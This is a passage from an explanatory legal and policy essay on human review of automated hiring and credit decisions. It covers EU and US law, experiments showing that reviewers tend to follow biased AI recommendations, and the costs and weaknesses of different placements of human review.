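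The ruling applies to a vendor regardless of whether its customers control it, which is the question that makes vendor liability uncertain in the United States. But the case was an easy one, and the Court didn't say whether a score still counts as the decision if banks depart from it a quarter of the time.

In February 2025 the Court added a right to a usable explanation. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, and suggested telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A plaintiff's expert does something similar with a swap test, but here the company has to do the work.

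### What Brussels has changed, and what it hasn't

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would allow automated decisions under certain conditions instead of prohibiting them with exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the member states' first draft seemed to drop this change.

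A later draft, published by the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, in May 2026, kept the right but loosened the contract exception. A company could treat an automated decision as necessary even if a human could have made it. That would help the employer in the hiring example a good deal, since recruiters could read 4,000 résumés. The employer would still have to provide a person to any rejected applicant who asked for one. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Council settled its negotiating position on October 21, but that the European Parliament did not have one yet. Article 22 therefore remains unchanged.

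Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has already loosened its version. Under a 2025 statute, firms can generally let software decide alone unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as race or health. They must still tell people about the decision and offer human intervention.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, to design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, notice when they are relying too much on the output, override it and stop the system. Organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it. The Act doesn't require that person to approve each decision, so monitoring the system as a whole might be enough.

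These duties do not apply yet. On June 29, the Council of the European Union held its final vote on an amendment that moved them to December 2, 2027 for a list of uses that includes employment (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026).

### American rules on notice and review

American rules mostly require employers to tell people about the software. New York City employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using an automated hiring tool. The notice must tell candidates how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. The Illinois statute on AI in job decisions also requires notice.

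An older Illinois law on AI analysis of video interviews does depend on whether a person takes part in the decision. An employer that relies solely on the analysis to choose whom to meet must report the race and ethnicity of the people it invites and rejects. If the employer adds a person to that decision, it no longer has to report the data that might reveal a disparity.

Federal law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, but it gives job applicants no such right. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, which surveyed 75 state and federal bills, notes that rules requiring reasons can give people more protection against software than against a manager. Most American employees have no right to know why they were fired, but a New Jersey bill would have given them written reasons and a chance to contest the decision if the employer had used an automated tool.

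California will come closest to Article 22 on January 1, 2027, when larger businesses must comply with its privacy agency's rules on automated decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and lending. Those businesses will have to give notice, explain how they used the software and let people opt out. One exception to the opt-out covers businesses that let people appeal to someone who can overturn the result. The rules apply only where no human is meaningfully involved. Involvement counts as meaningful only if the person can interpret the output, looks at other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Colorado's new statute is due to take effect the same day. The 2024 law it replaced would also have let people appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

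Legislators have been more willing to require a human decision-maker in health care. Since 2025, California has required that a licensed clinician make any decision by a health insurer to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary.

### How much software makes it a software decision

Rules like these need a test for when software has made the decision. Colorado's 2024 law used the term "substantial factor," defined to include any AI output that assists a decision and could change it. That definition would cover almost any score a recruiter glances at.

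New York City's rules are much narrower. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer may therefore be able to avoid coverage by adjusting the weights, even if the tool still largely determines the result. Suppose an employer gives equal weight to an AI agent's score and a recruiter's score. The recruiter gives nearly everyone between 60 and 80, with a standard deviation of 5, while the AI agent's scores have a standard deviation of 20. If the two scores are unrelated, the AI agent's score accounts for 400 / (400 + 25), or about 94%, of the variance in the total.

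Banks and colleagues expect human and AI decision-making to become so intertwined that they will be difficult or impossible to separate. For example, a recruiter may decide alone but read only an AI agent's summary of each résumé, in which case the agent has chosen which facts the recruiter sees.

A better test would be to have recruiters judge the same files without the agent's output, then count how many results change. Someone would still have to pick a cutoff, but the count would reflect what happened rather than what the employer's policy says. Disparate impact law mostly leaves the question unaddressed until a plaintiff sues the vendor.

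### Do reviewers correct the software?

All these rules depend on a person catching the software's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI*, the 2025 experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues mentioned earlier, tested whether people do this. It had 528 participants. The candidates were equally qualified, and the jobs covered 16 occupations, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst.

Participants who worked without the AI, or with an unbiased version, chose people from each racial group at about equal rates. When the AI's recommendations were severely biased, participants were slightly less biased than the AI but still followed it about 90% of the time, according to HR Dive. Bias fell by 13% among those who first took an implicit association test, a quick sorting exercise meant to reveal unconscious stereotypes.

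The experiment may exaggerate the problem because the candidates were equally good, so following the AI never meant turning down a better one, and because no real job depended on the choice. A recruiter who sees an excellent candidate marked for rejection has more reason to object. But many real decisions concern people near a cutoff, who are about equally good, and a small bias has the most effect in those cases.

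In a 2022 experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the AI that advised 181 professional recruiters. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI. This suggests that human review may become less useful as AI agents improve, because reviewers who rarely find mistakes stop looking for them.

Reviewers who do overrule the software don't always improve its decisions. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who made more exceptions to its recommendations hired people who left sooner. Overrides can also add bias. Alex Albright found that judges in Kentucky were more likely to depart from a lenient bail recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk level.

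Random overrides shrink a disparity a little. Suppose recruiters in the hiring example check every result of the screen and reverse one in ten at random. Group A's pass rate stays at 50%, because as many people lose a place as gain one. Group B's rises from 40% to 42%, because the screen rejected more of its members than it passed. The impact ratio goes from 0.80 to 0.84, and the remaining eight-point gap is still far too large to be due to chance. The employer gets this improvement by making the screen less accurate for everybody.

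*AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) argues that regulation has neglected AI's effect on reviewers' autonomy. Legislators treat the reviewer as a safeguard, although she may no longer be exercising much judgment of her own.

### Five places for a person

The employer can put a person back into the process at any of several points, and the cost varies widely between them. The figures below assume that a person spends five minutes on each file and half an hour on each appeal.

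| Place | Cost in the hiring example | Disparity it could catch | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 4,000 files, about 330 hours | A bad reason visible in one file, such as a penalty for a career gap | Reviewers follow the recommendation |
| Rejections only | 3,260 files, about 270 hours | Good candidates the AI agent missed | Reviewers never see the weak candidates it favored |
| Random sample, judged without seeing the AI agent's result | 800 files, about 65 hours | A gap that recruiters would not have produced | Recruiters may share the bias, and people outside the sample get no review |
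| Appeals | About 100 appeals, 50 hours | Mistakes an applicant can recognize | Few people appeal |
| The system's settings | A few days for each version | A gap across the whole applicant pool | Nobody notices an error in one person's file |

Even when a person reviews every case, a disparity is hard to see from individual files. A recruiter who checks 100 screening results will see about 25 applicants from group B. At group A's pass rate, 12 or 13 of them would have passed, and at the actual rate about 10 do. The recruiter wouldn't notice that difference, and it could easily be luck. Reviewing only the rejections saves some time and focuses on the people with a grievance. But if the employer has told its recruiters about the disparity, they may start reversing group B rejections for that reason, which brings race or sex into individual decisions and exposes the employer to a disparate treatment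 claim.

An employer can measure how the AI agent's decisions differ from recruiters' by having recruiters blindly review a random sample of files. With 400 files from each group, the gap between the recruiters' pass rates for the two groups has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If recruiters would have passed both groups at the same rate, the sample would show a statistically significant difference from the AI agent's ten-point gap about 80% of the time. The review also gives an applicant the evidence needed to show that the lack of human review caused the disparity, so the employer's lawyers may not welcome it.

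Appeals reduce the disparity least. Suppose 3% of the rejected applicants in each group appeal and half of them win. Group A gains 36 offers and group B gains 13, and the impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.72. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* argues more generally that case-by-case appeals are a poor remedy for a bias in the system. Appeals are valuable for other reasons, such as helping a person whose résumé the software misread.

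The person in charge of the settings can compare the 50% and 40% rates and change the system for everyone. Hiding the dates of career breaks and interviewing more people raised the impact ratio to 0.89 without a recruiter reviewing individual files. This is probably the best use of a person's time for reducing a disparity, combined with a blind sample to check the result. It would not satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, though, because European law calls for a person to consider the individual case, where a disparity is hardest to see.

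*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* suggests that having a person watch a system's decisions over time could also give the deployer constructive knowledge of a bias, meaning that the law would treat the deployer as having known about it. As with Amazon's résumé tool, that would weaken an employer's defense without proving intent. An employer concerned only with its next lawsuit might therefore prefer a reviewer who sees too few decisions to notice a bias.

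### Review that exists only on paper

Nominal human review can make it harder for an applicant to sue the vendor than no review would, because the vendor's liability as a legal agent depends on whether its software in effect made the decision. Chang points out that a rejection faster than any person could have managed is evidence that the software decided, and a plaintiff can cite it in her complaint before discovery.

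Suppose the vendor adds a page on which a recruiter must confirm each day's rejections in a batch. The AI agent's 740 offers and 3,260 rejections stay the same, but no rejection goes out at 1:50 in the morning any more, and the vendor can truthfully say that a person approved every one. The applicant has to prove that the recruiter was a rubber stamp. Chang suggests relying on the vendor's own advertising, if it claims to cut screening time by some percentage, or on statistics showing that nobody below a certain score ever gets an interview. The best evidence would be the software's logs. If the recruiter confirmed all 3,260 rejections in two hours, she spent about two seconds on each. But the applicant can demand those logs only if her complaint survives a motion to dismiss, and the new page makes that harder.

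Chang also relies on *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), in which supervisors hostile to an employee's military service led an executive who didn't share their hostility to fire him. The Supreme Court held that the executive's independent judgment did not by itself protect the hospital. This supports the idea that human approval doesn't break the chain of causation. But the supervisors in *Staub* intended to get the employee fired, and an AI agent may have no intent that the law recognizes, so the case is a weaker guide to liability for an agent's decisions.

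The confirmation page does little to protect the employer, because the employer still "uses" the AI agent's recommendations in the sense Title VII requires. It would also do little to protect a vendor in Europe. If recruiters approve nearly everything, the recommendations play the same determining role that the Court of Justice found SCHUFA's scores played.

Real review creates a different problem for applicants. Suppose 40 recruiters each handle 100 files and are free to disagree with the AI agent. If the disparity persists, no single recruiter's record will look suspicious, since a ten-point gap among 100 people has a z-score of only about 0.9. The employer can argue that the result came from 40 people using their own judgment. The women who sued Wal-Mart lost because of this kind of diffuse discretion.

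If the system stores the AI agent's recommendation before the recruiter opens the file, the recommendation and the recruiter's decision remain separate steps, and an expert can measure the disparity at each. An applicant whom the AI agent marked down could then challenge the recommendation as a practice of its own, provided she can show that recruiters usually followed it. Without that record, adding a person to the process makes it harder for anyone, including the employer, to find out where the disparity began.
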